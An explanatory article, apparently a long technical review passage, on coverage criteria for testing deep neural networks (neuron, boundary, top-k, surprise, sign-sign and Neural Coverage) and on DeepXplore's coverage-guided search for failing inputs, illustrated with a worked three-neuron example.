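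D raises h₃ to 1, well above the 0.6 seen in training, so it increases both measures. A tester looking for new boundary coverage would have reason to keep it. But the input (0.9, 0.9) increases both just as much, and the network handles it correctly. E stays within the training range, so it increases neither.

D also reaches the maximum possible boundary coverage for this network, which is only one in six. No valid input can raise h₁ or h₂ above 1. A ReLU neuron cannot output less than zero, so it cannot go below its lower boundary if its output was ever zero in training. A low percentage therefore does not necessarily mean that the tests are poor.

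A higher coverage score does not necessarily mean that the tests probe unusual cases. MNIST has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. If the two sets are alike, a neuron's highest output over all 70,000 images has a one in seven chance of coming from a test image, so strong neuron activation coverage should be about 14% by luck alone. Ma and colleagues measured 13.5% for the network LeNet-4 and 14.9% for LeNet-5, but 38.5% for LeNet-1. Usman and colleagues found about 1% for their own copies of all three. Differences in how the teams trained the networks or recorded the neurons' output ranges may explain the gap, but either way the measure is not very stable.

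### Comparing the neurons in a layer

**Top-k coverage**, also from *DeepGauge*, needs neither a threshold nor the training data. It ranks the neurons in each layer by activation:

TKNCov(T, k) = |{n in N : n is among the k most active neurons in its layer for at least one x in T}| / |N|

Ma and colleagues argue that neurons in the same layer often play similar roles and that the most active ones indicate the network's main functions. With k set to 1, the suite A, B, C again covers all three neurons, so adding D or E cannot increase coverage.

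*Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025) gives the formula incorrectly, with sums in place of a union of sets. Taken literally, that version counts a neuron again each time it reaches the top k, so coverage could exceed 100%.

Ma and colleagues also count **top-k patterns**. A pattern lists the k most active neurons in every layer for one input, and the measure is the number of different patterns that the suite produces. Ties can make this measure miss new combinations of active neurons, such as h₁ and h₃ in E. With k = 2, h₂ and h₃ tie for second place at zero for A, and h₁ and h₂ do for C. If the lower-numbered neuron wins a tie, C has already produced the pattern h₁ and h₃. If the higher-numbered neuron wins, A has. ReLU neurons are often at zero, so such ties can easily arise.

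In large networks, almost every image can produce its own pattern, so counting patterns tells us little more than counting images. The 5,000 photographs produced 4,999 top-1 patterns in both VGG-19 and ResNet-50, while the 10,000 MNIST test images produced only 76 in LeNet-1.

Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018), in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, object that all these criteria only count neurons that meet some condition. They argue that the counts give little information about how valuable an individual input is and ignore how far an activation lies outside the usual range. Their alternative, **surprise coverage**, lists an input's activations, from the whole network or only one layer, and compares this list, called an activation trace, with those of the training examples.

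They measure surprise in two ways. The first estimates how common similar traces were among the m training examples:

f(x) = (1/m) × Σ K(trace of x − trace of xᵢ)

surprise of x = −log f(x)

K is a bell-shaped function that is large when two traces are close together, and the sum runs over all training examples xᵢ. An input with few close neighbours has a small f(x) and therefore a high surprise.

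The second way uses distances between traces and works only for networks that sort inputs into classes. Let a be the distance from the new input's trace to the nearest training trace that the network puts in the same class. Let b be the distance from that training trace to the nearest one in a different class. The surprise is a/b, which tends to be large when the input is far from its own class relative to the gap between classes.

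If A, B, C and F are the three-neuron network's whole training set, the surprise of E can be calculated as follows. The network puts E in the class "differ", and the nearest training example in that class is A. The distance between their traces is √(0.6² + 0.4²), or 0.72. The nearest example to A in the class "close" is F, at a distance of 0.6. The surprise of E is therefore 0.72/0.6 = 1.20. An ordinary input such as (0.9, 0.1), which the network classifies correctly, has a surprise of only 0.33.

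Surprise coverage divides the values from 0 to some upper limit U into n equal buckets:

SC(T) = (buckets that contain the surprise of at least one input in T) / n

With a limit of 2 and four buckets, (0.9, 0.1) falls into the first bucket and E into the third. E would therefore add surprise coverage, although it added no k-multisection coverage. But the input (1, 0.45) has a surprise of 1.06, which puts it in the same bucket as E, and the network answers it correctly. If a suite already contained that input, adding E would not increase its surprise coverage.

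The upper limit is necessary because inputs can be arbitrarily surprising and some are irrelevant. Kim and colleagues give the example of showing a traffic sign to a network that classifies animals. They want a test suite to range from familiar inputs to quite surprising ones, up to a limit that the tester has to choose.

### Connections between layers

In programs, a decision often depends on several conditions. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, use the example "(a > 3 or b = 0) and c ≠ 4". The criterion that aviation software must meet at the highest level of criticality is modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC. It requires tests to show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Four tests are enough here:

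| Test | a > 3 | b = 0 | c ≠ 4 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | false | true | false | false |
| 2 | true | false | true | true |
| 3 | false | false | true | false |
| 4 | false | true | true | true |

Tests 1 and 2 already make every condition true once and false once, and produce both outcomes. But all three conditions change between them, so they don't show which one changed the outcome. Tests 2 and 3 differ only in the condition on a, tests 3 and 4 only in the one on b, and tests 1 and 4 only in the one on c. The outcome changes within each of these pairs.

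Sun and colleagues treat a neuron as a decision and the neurons in the layer before it as its conditions. In place of true and false, they use the sign of the sum that a neuron computes before ReLU, counting zero as positive. Their **sign-sign coverage** is the share of pairs of neurons in adjacent layers for which the test suite contains two inputs that meet three requirements:

1. The sign of the earlier neuron changes.
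2. The signs of all other neurons in the earlier layer stay the same.
3. The sign of the later neuron changes.

The final step of the three-neuron network can serve as a later neuron with the sum h₁ + h₂ + 0.6h₃ − 0.5. Between F and E, h₃ changes from negative to positive, h₁ and h₂ keep their signs, and the answer changes from "close" to "differ". F and E therefore cover the pair formed by h₃ and the output. This result is promising because it identifies the connection that contains the fault.

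F and (1, 0.4) also cover the same pair, and the network gets both right. Between these two inputs, h₁ rises from 0.4 to 0.6, which would change the answer even without h₃. *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (2018) requires the other neurons to keep their signs "to ensure that the change is independent". Keeping the same value does ensure this for true-or-false conditions, but a neuron can keep its sign while its activation changes a great deal, so sign-sign coverage is a weaker guarantee than MC/DC.

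Some pairs may also be hard or impossible to cover. The sum for h₁ is always the negative of the sum for h₂, so their signs normally change together. A tester can change one without the other only by including an input whose two numbers are equal, which makes both sums zero.

Sun and colleagues define three variants that replace one or both sign changes with a large change in value. They introduced these because a network's answer can change without any neuron in the previous layer switching on or off. The tester decides what counts as large. In their experiments, they required the later neuron's value to at least double for one variant and to grow at least fivefold for another.

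They also prove that a suite with full sign-sign coverage must have full neuron coverage at a threshold of zero. But a suite can have full neuron coverage and very little sign-sign coverage. On the standard test images, Usman and colleagues measured neuron coverage of 100%, 91% and 96% for LeNet-1, LeNet-4 and LeNet-5, and sign-sign coverage of 6%, 44% and 11%. The stricter criterion leaves much more room to tell good suites from bad ones, but it isn't necessarily better at finding faults.

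**Path coverage** goes further still. In a program, it requires tests to follow every possible route through the code. The closest equivalent for a ReLU network is to require every possible combination of neurons being on and off. Sun and colleagues make this comparison when they discuss an earlier criterion called safety coverage, which divides the possible inputs into regions with the same combination:

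path coverage of T = (regions that contain at least one input in T) / (total number of regions)

Three neurons have eight combinations of on and off, but h₁ and h₂ can't both be on, which leaves six. A, B and C cover three of them. F adds nothing because it has the same combination as A. E adds a fourth because it is the first input with both h₁ and h₃ on. But D has the same combination as C, and only D fails. Even full path coverage wouldn't guarantee finding a failing input, since inputs that switch on the same neurons can still get different answers.

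### What the criteria cost to compute

The table below applies the criteria to one of the networks that Sun and colleagues trained on MNIST. The network has hidden layers of 67, 22 and 63 neurons, 152 in total.

| Criterion | Needs training data? | Number of items to cover |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | No | 152 |
| k-multisection coverage, k = 1,000 | Yes | 152,000 |
| Neuron boundary coverage | Yes | 304 |
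| Strong neuron activation coverage | Yes | 152 |
| Top-k coverage | No | 152 |
| Surprise coverage | Yes | As many buckets as the tester chooses |
| Sign-sign coverage | No | 2,860 pairs between hidden layers |
| Path coverage | No | Up to 2¹⁵², about 6 × 10⁴⁵ |

Neuron coverage takes the least computation of these criteria. The tester runs the network once for each test input and notes which neurons exceeded the threshold. Top-k coverage also requires ranking each layer's neurons. The criteria based on ranges also require running the network on every training example, but only once for each trained network. With k set to 10,000, k-multisection coverage for ResNet-50's 94,059 neurons has about 940 million sections, which is a lot to record but still feasible.

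Surprise coverage takes more computation because the tester compares each new input with many training examples. For the likelihood version, Kim and colleagues reduce the computation by using a single layer and ignoring neurons whose activation hardly varies. For classifiers, they also compare an input only with training examples that the network puts in the same class.

Sign-sign coverage requires comparing pairs of inputs. A suite of 10,000 images contains nearly 50 million pairs, and the tester may have to check each one against many pairs of neurons. Usman and colleagues therefore calculate sign-sign coverage in a separate part of their tool and group neurons in large networks.

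Finding inputs that raise sign-sign coverage is harder than measuring it. For small and medium-sized networks, Sun and colleagues use linear programming, a method for optimizing under linear constraints. Linear programming works here because a ReLU network is linear as long as no neuron switches on or off. For larger networks they use gradients instead, which is faster but may miss a suitable pair of inputs even when one exists.

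Path coverage is impractical for all but tiny networks. Many of the combinations may be impossible, but usually far too many remain to test. Sun and colleagues call the approach computationally intractable.

### Coverage in safety standards

Safety standards already require code coverage for some conventional software. For example, the European space standard ECSS-E-ST-40C requires 100% statement coverage at two levels of criticality, according to Ma and colleagues. Manufacturers would find it convenient if a similar percentage could help certify a neural network.

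Huang and colleagues wrote that it was still unclear how to extend standards such as DO-178C for aviation and MISRA for cars to systems containing neural networks, which lack both a specification and the logical structure of ordinary code. They also cited a 2018 proposal by Salay and Czarnecki to use the new criteria for cars much like the old ones, with different criteria for different levels of risk.

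In 2022, Usman and colleagues expected criteria such as neuron coverage and sign-sign coverage to be more likely to enter certification than surprise coverage, because they resemble measures that engineers already use. Resemblance is a poor reason to trust a criterion, though regulators may well choose that way. F and (1, 0.4) satisfy the definition of sign-sign coverage without isolating the effect of every neuron. An aviation engineer who reads that a network has full sign-sign coverage could easily assume that the tests did isolate these effects, because MC/DC tests do so for every condition.

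## Formal arguments about neurons as units of coverage

The case for neuron coverage is mostly an argument by analogy with code. Pei and colleagues don't set it out in steps, but it amounts to this:

1. Code that never runs can't reveal its fault.
2. In the same way, a neuron that never activates holds logic that the tests have not exercised.
3. Each neuron carries its own rule.
4. Tests that activate more neurons therefore test more of the network's rules.

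The claim about code is sound, since a line that never runs can't affect the output. The claims about neurons are much weaker.

### Inactive neurons

A network computes every neuron for every input. Pei and colleagues correctly point out that a neuron with an output of zero has no influence on later neurons, since zero times any weight is zero. However, zero can be the wrong output for that neuron.

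In the three-neuron network from the previous section, suppose that training had given h₁ a bias of −1, so that h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − 1). The two input numbers are never more than 1 apart, so h₁ would be zero for every valid input and no test could cover it. But the input A = (1, 0) would still expose the fault, because all three neurons would be zero and the network would output "close" for two numbers that are as far apart as possible. A neuron that is never active can therefore cause a failure in a way that a line of code that never runs can't.

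Thresholds above zero weaken the analogy further, because a neuron can then affect the answer without counting as active. At a threshold of 0.5, the failing input E = (0.9, 0.5) activates no neurons, so a tester who ranked inputs by the number of neurons they activate would put E last. But E puts h₁ and h₃ at 0.4 each, which raises the score to 0.64 and produces the wrong answer.

With some activation functions, a neuron with a low output can still strongly influence the next layer. Pei and colleagues write that a neuron's influence decreases as its output gets lower, but they list the hyperbolic tangent, whose outputs range from −1 to 1, among the common activation functions. With that function, an output of −0.9 changes the sums in the next layer as much as an output of 0.9 does, but only 0.9 exceeds a threshold of zero.

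When Pei and colleagues timed how quickly their tool could reach 100% neuron coverage, they left out the fully connected layers of the digit, photograph and driving networks. Each neuron in these layers takes input from every neuron in the previous layer, and they found some very hard to activate. If an inactive neuron does hold untested logic, a tester should worry most about the ones that are hardest to activate.

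A weaker version of the premise is still reasonable. If no test in a large suite activates a neuron that was often active in training, the suite probably lacks some kind of input found in the training data.

### Does each neuron carry its own rule?

According to Pei and colleagues, each neuron tends to extract a specific feature "instead of collaborating with other neurons", and so learns different rules from the others. They cite one study that visualized what neurons in image networks respond to and another that found a neuron tracking sentiment in a network trained on reviews. In a footnote, they acknowledge that one can't always match a neuron to a particular object or property.

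Some neurons do specialize. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes work from 2015 and 2016 in which researchers inspected language networks by hand and found neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets or line length. But Barez and colleagues trace the opposite idea, that a network spreads a concept over many units, to work by Hinton and colleagues in 1986, three decades before neuron coverage.

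In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021) trained a classifier for handwritten digits that had a layer of only two neurons, and plotted the two outputs against each other. Images of different digits fell into different regions of the plot, so the two neurons jointly distinguished the ten digits. Images of the digit 1 were enough to activate both neurons, so a test suite could reach full coverage of that layer without containing any other digit.

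A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is called polysemantic. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) reports that most neurons in transformers, the networks behind current language models, are polysemantic.

This can happen even when a network has as many neurons as features. Suppose it has two neurons and represents two features, f₁ and f₂. Each feature could have its own neuron, or the neurons could be set to (f₁ − f₂)/√2 and (f₁ + f₂)/√2, which hold the same information rotated by 45 degrees. In the second case, an input with f₁ at a strength of 1 and no f₂ gives both neurons an output of 0.71. A test suite with only this input has full coverage at a threshold of 0.5, although it never tests f₂.

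A network may also represent more features than it has neurons, which researchers call superposition. For example, a single neuron without a ReLU could output v = f₁ − f₂, where each feature is usually 0 and occasionally 1. The next layer can recover f₁ as ReLU(v) and f₂ as ReLU(−v). This fails only when both features are present, because v is then 0 and the next layer detects neither.

Such errors are rare if the features are rare. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) explain that a decoder with a ReLU can recover two features stored in one dimension almost perfectly if both are rare enough. A linear decoder always leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

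This is close to the worst case for a tester. An input that contains only f₁ covers the neuron at a threshold of zero, so the tester has no reason to try f₂. The network fails on inputs that contain both features, and those inputs leave the neuron at zero. The problem grows with the number of features. If a layer represents 5,000 features with 1,000 neurons, 1,000 inputs with one feature each could cover every neuron and leave at least 4,000 features untested.

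The amount of superposition in large networks is uncertain. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a paper on finding features inside the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, credits Elhage and colleagues with showing in 2022 that superposition occurs in some toy networks. Barez and colleagues consider polysemantic neurons widely observed, but treat superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. Polysemantic neurons don't prove that superposition occurs because, as Shi and colleagues note, a simple rotation also produces them.

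*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) argues that the usual measurements exaggerate superposition. Those measurements count a neuron that responds to both "financial bank" and "river bank" as polysemantic, but it may be detecting the word "bank". In the paper's experiments, most neurons that responded to both senses of a word were detecting the word itself, and only a small remainder showed genuine superposition.

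This finding doesn't help neuron coverage much. If the same neurons respond to both senses of "bank", a test suite that uses the word only for money will cover all of them, and the coverage figure won't show that the river sense is missing.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* also notes that a layer can contain both single-purpose and polysemantic neurons, and that a network may reserve the single-purpose ones for its most important or frequent features. If so, neuron coverage works best for common features, which ordinary test data already contains, and worst for rare ones, which a tester is more likely to miss.

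Even if every neuron had one clear function, some rules would involve several neurons at once. In Pei and colleagues' clown example, a network mistakes a clown for a car when a "nose" neuron and a "red" neuron are both active. An ordinary face activates the first and a red car activates the second, so those two pictures cover both neurons without testing the combination that causes the error.

### Changing coverage without changing any answer

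There is a further problem with thresholds above zero, and the derivation of it here is the author's own. For any positive number c,

ReLU(c × u) = c × ReLU(u)

One can therefore multiply a neuron's incoming weights and bias by c and divide its outgoing weights by c without changing any of the network's outputs. The neuron's activation becomes c times as large, but its contribution to the next layer stays the same.

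In the three-neuron network, doubling the incoming weights and bias of h₃ and halving its outgoing weight gives

h₃ = ReLU(2x₁ + 2x₂ − 2)

score = h₁ + h₂ + 0.3h₃

| Input | h₃ before | h₃ after | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B = (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C = (0.7, 0.7) | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the suite A, B, C covers two of the three neurons before the change and all three after it. The two networks give the same answer to every input, so they fail on the same inputs and the tests have not improved.

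The effect can be as large as one likes. If c is 0.01 for all three neurons, the same suite covers none of them.

A threshold of exactly zero avoids this problem, because multiplying by a positive number never changes whether an output is above zero. K-multisection and boundary coverage avoid it too, since each neuron's training range grows by the same factor as its activations. Top-k coverage is still affected. For the input (1, 0.4), h₁ is the most active neuron in the original network, at 0.6 against 0.4 for h₃, but doubling h₃ raises it to 0.8 and makes it the most active. Rescaling each layer's outputs to lie between 0 and 1, as Pei and colleagues do, doesn't fix the problem either. For the input (1, 0.7), doubling h₃ lowers the rescaled output of h₁ from 0.43 to 0.21.

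Code coverage has a similar weakness, since splitting the comparison with `0xdeadbeef` into four steps adds branches without changing what the program does. But however the programmer writes the code, a line that didn't run didn't contribute to the output, whereas a neuron whose activation is below a positive threshold can still contribute.

The rescaling argument shows that coverage at a positive threshold depends partly on the size of the network's weights. Two copies of a network from separate training runs could differ in coverage for that reason alone. The argument doesn't prove that coverage figures are useless in practice, since nobody rescales a network to make a test suite's coverage look better.

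### Neural Coverage

Yuan and colleagues concluded that researchers should stop counting individual neurons. They presented an alternative, Neural Coverage (NLC), at the software engineering conference ICSE in 2023. NLC measures how widely the outputs of a whole layer vary over a test suite, without dividing them into active and inactive.

One argument against neuron coverage is that it discards too much information. It records only whether any input in the test suite has pushed a neuron above the threshold, so once a neuron is covered, further inputs can't change its status. For one ResNet-50 network, the training images alone reached 100% neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.2, so the metric could not have guided any further testing of that network.

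Yuan and colleagues list eight requirements for a good criterion:

1. It describes the continuous output of a neuron precisely.
2. It captures correlations between neurons.
3. It takes account of how the outputs of a layer are distributed.
4. It responds to density, meaning how crowded or empty different parts of that distribution are.
5. It can make use of the training data.
6. A computer can calculate it with matrix operations, which graphics processors do quickly.
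7. Updating it for a new input is cheap.
8. It has no settings, such as a threshold, for the tester to choose.

"Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing: A Layer-Wise and Distribution-Aware Criterion" presents NLC as the only criterion that meets all eight of its design requirements. The requirements are sensible, but none requires a test suite with more coverage to find more faults.

NLC starts from covariance. For two neurons i and j with outputs oᵢ and oⱼ,

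cov(i, j) = average of (oᵢ − mean of oᵢ) × (oⱼ − mean of oⱼ)

where the averages run over the test suite. The covariance is positive if the two outputs tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. The covariance of a neuron with itself is its variance, which measures how spread out its outputs are. For a layer of m neurons, NLC adds up the absolute values of all the covariances and divides by m²:

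NLC of a layer = (1/m²) × Σ |cov(i, j)|

The NLC of the network is the sum over its layers.

For the suite A, B, C, the hidden layer of the original three-neuron network has these covariances:

| | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 0.222 | −0.111 | −0.044 |
| h₂ | −0.111 | 0.222 | −0.044 |
| h₃ | −0.044 | −0.044 | 0.036 |

The absolute values add up to 0.88, and dividing by 9 gives an NLC of 0.098. NLC also depends on the scale of the weights. Doubling h₃ as before raises the NLC to 0.129 without changing the network's answers.

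To compare NLC with older criteria, Yuan and colleagues built test suites that they could rank by diversity. One was the ordinary test set of CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures in ten classes. The others were copies of just 100 test images, with random noise added. The table shows how much coverage of ResNet-50 each suite added beyond that of the training data.

| Test suite | Added k-multisection coverage, k = 100 | Added NLC |
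|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary test images | 8.5 percentage points | 1.03 |
| 10,000 noisy copies of 100 images | 27.0 percentage points | 0.05 |
| 100,000 noisy copies of 100 images | 28.4 percentage points | 0.47 |

K-multisection coverage scored the noisy copies far higher than the real pictures, which is a bad result for a measure of how thorough a test suite is. NLC ranked the ordinary test set first on this network and on the others tested. The comparison depends on accepting the paper's own ranking of the suites, which other researchers have since disputed.

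### What a criterion should guarantee

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, argue that NLC isn't a coverage criterion. Two of them, Jinhan Kim and Shin Yoo, helped design surprise coverage, one of the measures that Yuan and colleagues criticized, but their main objections to NLC are mathematical, so anyone can check them.

They expect three properties of any criterion. It should be monotonic, so that adding a test never lowers coverage (for test suites X ⊆ Y, f(X) ≤ f(Y)). It should give the same value whatever order the tests run in. It should also have a known maximum, so that developers can set a target and decide when to stop.

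Neuron coverage has all three properties: a neuron stays covered once a test has covered it, the order of the tests does not matter, and the maximum is 100%. NLC lacks them because it uses variance, which is a kind of average, and adding typical inputs lowers it.

Kim and colleagues give an example with a single neuron. If two tests produce activations of 10 and −10, their variance is 100. Adding two tests with activations of 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, even though the larger suite still contains the first two tests.

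The same thing happens in the three-neuron network. Adding the failing input E to the suite A, B, C lowers the hidden layer's NLC from 0.098 to 0.081. Adding (0.9, 0.9), which the network handles correctly, raises it to 0.101.

Yuan and colleagues knew that variance could fall, so they update NLC only when a new input increases it. Under this rule, E would not count. The rule also makes the result depend on the order of the tests. If the tests at ±10 run first, the variance is 100 and the tests at ±5 change nothing. If the tests at ±5 run first, the variance is 25 and the tests at ±10 raise it only to 62.5.

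Kim and colleagues measured this effect by shuffling the ordinary test sets 20 times for each of three networks. On CIFAR-10, the lowest value was between 0.84% and 4.22% below the highest. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the gap was between 7.46% and 10.42%. These gaps are between the extremes of 20 runs, so two random orders will usually differ by less. Such gaps would not have reversed the ranking in Yuan and colleagues' table, where the differences are much larger, but they could easily reverse a comparison between two similar suites.

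The update rule may also explain why ten times as many noisy copies added about nine times as much NLC in that table, even though the variance of the copies shouldn't depend much on how many there are. If the value can only go up, a longer run has more chances to raise it.

Kim and colleagues blame these defects on the decision not to use thresholds or other settings. They say a continuous criterion with the right properties might be possible, perhaps one that measures volume. For one neuron, this could be the difference between its highest and lowest output. This difference is 20 for the four tests in the example, in any order, and adding a test can never reduce it. But it has no fixed maximum, and it ignores gaps in the middle of the range. With thousands of neurons, the corresponding volume would take a lot of computation.

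NLC has no maximum either, so developers can't express it as a percentage or use it to tell how much testing remains or when to stop. Yuan and colleagues left out a maximum deliberately, and advise developers to push the value as high as they can. They argue, fairly, that reaching 100% on an older criterion such as neuron coverage doesn't mean the tests have revealed everything the network can do.

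### Losing information in the sum

Kim and colleagues also object to how NLC combines layers. They found that the last layer contributed over 89% of the total in every case, probably because of differences in scale, since a layer whose outputs are ten times as large has variances a hundred times as large. Yuan and colleagues meant to take account of every layer, though the result could be defended because later layers tend to represent more abstract features and researchers often choose a late layer anyway. Kim and colleagues suggest reporting each layer separately, but one test suite may then score higher than another on some layers and lower on others, so that neither is clearly better.

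Within a layer, adding up absolute values loses most of the information about which neurons vary together. Kim and colleagues compare two covariance matrices for three neurons:

```
4  1  0        4  0  2
1  4  1        0  4  0
0  1  4        2  0  4
```

In the matrix on the left, the first neuron varies with the second and the second with the third. In the matrix on the right, the first varies with the third and the second is independent of both. The entries of each matrix add up to 16, so NLC gives them the same score.

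The proposed alternative is the determinant of the matrix, which reflects the volume that the data occupies. It is the product of the matrix's eigenvalues, which measure the data's spread along its main directions. The determinant is 56 for the matrix on the left and 48 for the one on the right.

The determinant takes longer to compute, and Kim and colleagues admit that it would not fix NLC's fundamental problems. For a single neuron, the determinant equals the variance, so in their example it would fall from 100 to 62.5.

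It also introduces a difficulty that they don't discuss. The determinant is zero unless the suite has more inputs than the layer has neurons, and it is also zero if any neuron gives the same output for every input. It is zero for the suite A, B, C. ReLU neurons that never switch on are common enough to make this a serious obstacle.

### The dispute over the test suites

The rest of the critique concerns Yuan and colleagues' experiments, which assumed that some test suites should have more coverage than others. Kim and colleagues reply that noisy copies of 100 images can produce quite diverse activations in a network. They compared the distribution of neuron activations for such copies with that for the full CIFAR-10 test set. The distribution for copies of 100 randomly chosen images was very close to the test set's, while the distribution for copies of 100 similar images differed from it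 about 200 times as much.

This shows that diversity depends on how one measures it, but I find it only partly convincing. A suite can match the full test set's overall distribution of activations and still lack most of that set's objects and scenes.

Yuan and colleagues had also altered 1,000 test images with methods for making adversarial examples, but kept only changes that left the network's answer the same. They reasoned that these images should have less coverage than the full set of 10,000, because there were fewer of them and they caused no new errors. They found that NLC was the only criterion they tested that ranked the suites this way for every network.

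Kim and colleagues used DeepCrime, a tool that imitates mistakes developers make when building and training a network, to create 101 faulty networks, called mutants. Images altered without changing the original network's answer exposed 46 of the mutants, and the ordinary test set exposed 44. Kim and colleagues suggest that the alterations move images closer to the boundary between two answers, where a slightly different network is more likely to give a different answer.

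A difference of two mutants on one collection of images is enough to show that one can't assume altered images make worse tests, but not that they make better ones. The experiment also compares test suites by the faults they expose, which is more relevant to a tester than agreement with a ranking the researchers chose in advance.

In a separate experiment, Yuan and colleagues used NLC to guide a search for failing inputs. Kim and colleagues call this experiment properly designed. NLC's lack of a maximum matters less here, because a fuzzer only has to decide whether to keep the latest input.

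## Tools that use neuron coverage to search for failing inputs

A search for failing inputs can use neuron coverage even if the final percentage means little, because the search only needs a sign that an input has reached something new. Pei and colleagues introduced neuron coverage together with DeepXplore, a tool that searches this way, and other groups had built at least four more by the end of 2018. All five found failing inputs, usually in large numbers, but it is much harder to tell how much neuron coverage contributed.

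### How DeepXplore searches

DeepXplore gives the same input to several networks designed for the same task and treats disagreement as a sign that at least one of them is wrong. This means nobody has to label the input with the right answer. Programmers call this method differential testing and have long used it on C compilers and PDF viewers.

The search starts from a seed, such as an unlabelled photograph, to which every network gives the same answer c. DeepXplore picks one network at random as the target and then repeats these steps:

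1. It picks a neuron that no test has covered so far.
2. It computes the gradient of the objective below with respect to the input.
3. It adjusts the gradient to keep the input realistic, and moves the input one step in that direction.
4. If the target now disagrees with the other networks, DeepXplore saves the input, updates its record of covered neurons and goes on to the next seed.

objective = (other networks' total confidence in c) − λ₁ × (target's confidence in c) + λ₂ × (activation of the uncovered neuron)

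The first two terms reward an input for which the target no longer gives the shared answer but the other networks still do. The last term rewards new coverage. The tester chooses the weights λ₁ and λ₂. AFL changes inputs without predicting the effect and uses coverage only to decide which inputs to keep, whereas DeepXplore calculates which change should activate a new neuron.

The three-neuron network from the earlier sections shows how the terms interact. Suppose a second network is identical except that its weight on h₃ is zero, so it is always right. Both networks output "close" for the seed (0.7, 0.6). Let the faulty network be the target, use the negative of a network's score as its confidence in "close", and set λ₁ to 1 and the step size to 0.1. The parts shared by the two scores cancel, leaving 0.6h₃, which has a gradient of (0.6, 0.6).

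Now suppose that the threshold is 0.5 and the uncovered neuron is h₁, whose gradient is (1, −1). The result depends on λ₂:

| λ₂ | Change per step | Where the search ends | h₁ at the end | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.06, 0.06) | (0.94, 0.84), after 4 steps | 0.10 | Only the target answers "differ", wrongly |
| 1 | (0.16, −0.04) | (0.86, 0.56), after 1 step | 0.30 | Only the target answers "differ", wrongly |
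| 3 | (0.36, −0.24) | (1, 0), after 3 steps | 1.00 | Both answer "differ", correctly |

A modest weight shortens the search here, because raising h₁ also raises the target's score. With a heavy weight, the search covers the neuron but misses the failing input, because it pushes the two numbers so far apart that "differ" becomes the right answer. It then gets stuck in a corner where the networks agree.

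If the uncovered neuron were h₂, the coverage term would have no effect, because h₂ is off at the seed and its gradient is zero. The same is true of any ReLU neuron whose sum is below zero, and at a threshold of zero, most neurons still left to cover are in this state. A tester could avoid the problem by using the sum before ReLU. In image networks, a tool can also count a whole filter, which the network applies at many positions in the image, as one neuron and average its outputs. This makes the problem less serious because the average is zero only if the filter is off everywhere.

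The adjustment in step 3 depends on the kind of input. For images, DeepXplore can brighten or darken every pixel by the same amount, change only one small rectangle, or add tiny black patches that imitate dirt on a lens. For Android apps, it can only add entries to the manifest, the file in which an app declares its components and permissions, so the code doesn't change and a malicious app stays malicious.

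### What DeepXplore found

Pei and colleagues used 2,000 random seeds in each run. The table gives the range over the three networks for each kind of input.

| Input | Differences found per network |
|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 827 to 1,968 |
| Photographs | 1,969 to 1,996 |
| Driving frames | 1,720 to 1,930 |
| PDF files | 789 to 1,253 |
| Android apps | 2,000 for all three |

In one example, a driving network correctly steers left for one frame but steers right, into the guardrail, for a slightly darker version of it. On an ordinary laptop, the search found an average of about one such input per second. One confirmed example is enough to show that a network can fail this way, however the example was found. But the first two terms of the objective can lead to failing inputs alone, and Pei and colleagues set λ₂ to only 0.1 for most of these runs, so we can't tell from the totals whether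 coverage helped.

Disagreement also has limits as an oracle. It doesn't show which network is wrong, so Pei and colleagues treat the majority's answer as correct when they need a label. It also misses any mistake that all the networks share. Pei and colleagues consider shared mistakes unlikely for independently built and trained networks, but the three networks they tested for each task were trained on largely the same kind of data, and a gap in that data could cause all three to make the same mistake.

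DeepXplore takes longer to find inputs that two networks classify differently when the networks are similar. It needed about 70 steps on average to find one for LeNet-1 and a copy with one more filter per layer, and 257 steps when the training sets differed by 10,000 examples. When they differed by a single example, it found none within 1,000 steps. *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?* (2022) also says the method doesn't scale to state-of-the-art networks because it needs several networks.

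One experiment used failing inputs to trace a known fault, nines mislabelled as ones in a network's training data. DeepXplore looked for images that this network classified as 1 and a correctly trained one classified as 9. Pei and colleagues then searched the training set for the images most similar to these and identified 95.6% of the mislabelled examples. This is better evidence than a count of differences, though a developer who already had a correctly trained network would have little need for the method.

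### Switching off the coverage term

Pei and colleagues tested the coverage term by running the search with λ₂ at 0 and at 1. They did this three times on handwritten digits, with a threshold of 0.25. Each cell in the table gives the result without the coverage term, then the result with it. Distance is the sum of the absolute differences in pixel values between a generated image and its seed.

| Run | Differences found | Neuron coverage | Mean distance from the seed |
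|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 871 → 776 | 69.4% → 70.6% | 237.9 → 283.3 |
| 2 | 789 → 680 | 66.7% → 67.8% | 194.6 → 253.2 |
| 3 | 734 → 658 | 68.9% → 70.2% | 170.8 → 182.7 |

Compared with a search that ignored coverage, the search with the coverage term found 10% to 14% fewer differences. Its coverage was only 1.1 to 1.3 percentage points higher, which would be about three neurons in the largest digit network.

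Pei and colleagues argue that the variety of failing images matters more than their number, because a tester can produce any number of failing images with the same root cause by making tiny changes to one of them. They believe that the coverage term steers the search away from such repeats, and they take the greater distance from the seed as evidence that the remaining images are more diverse.

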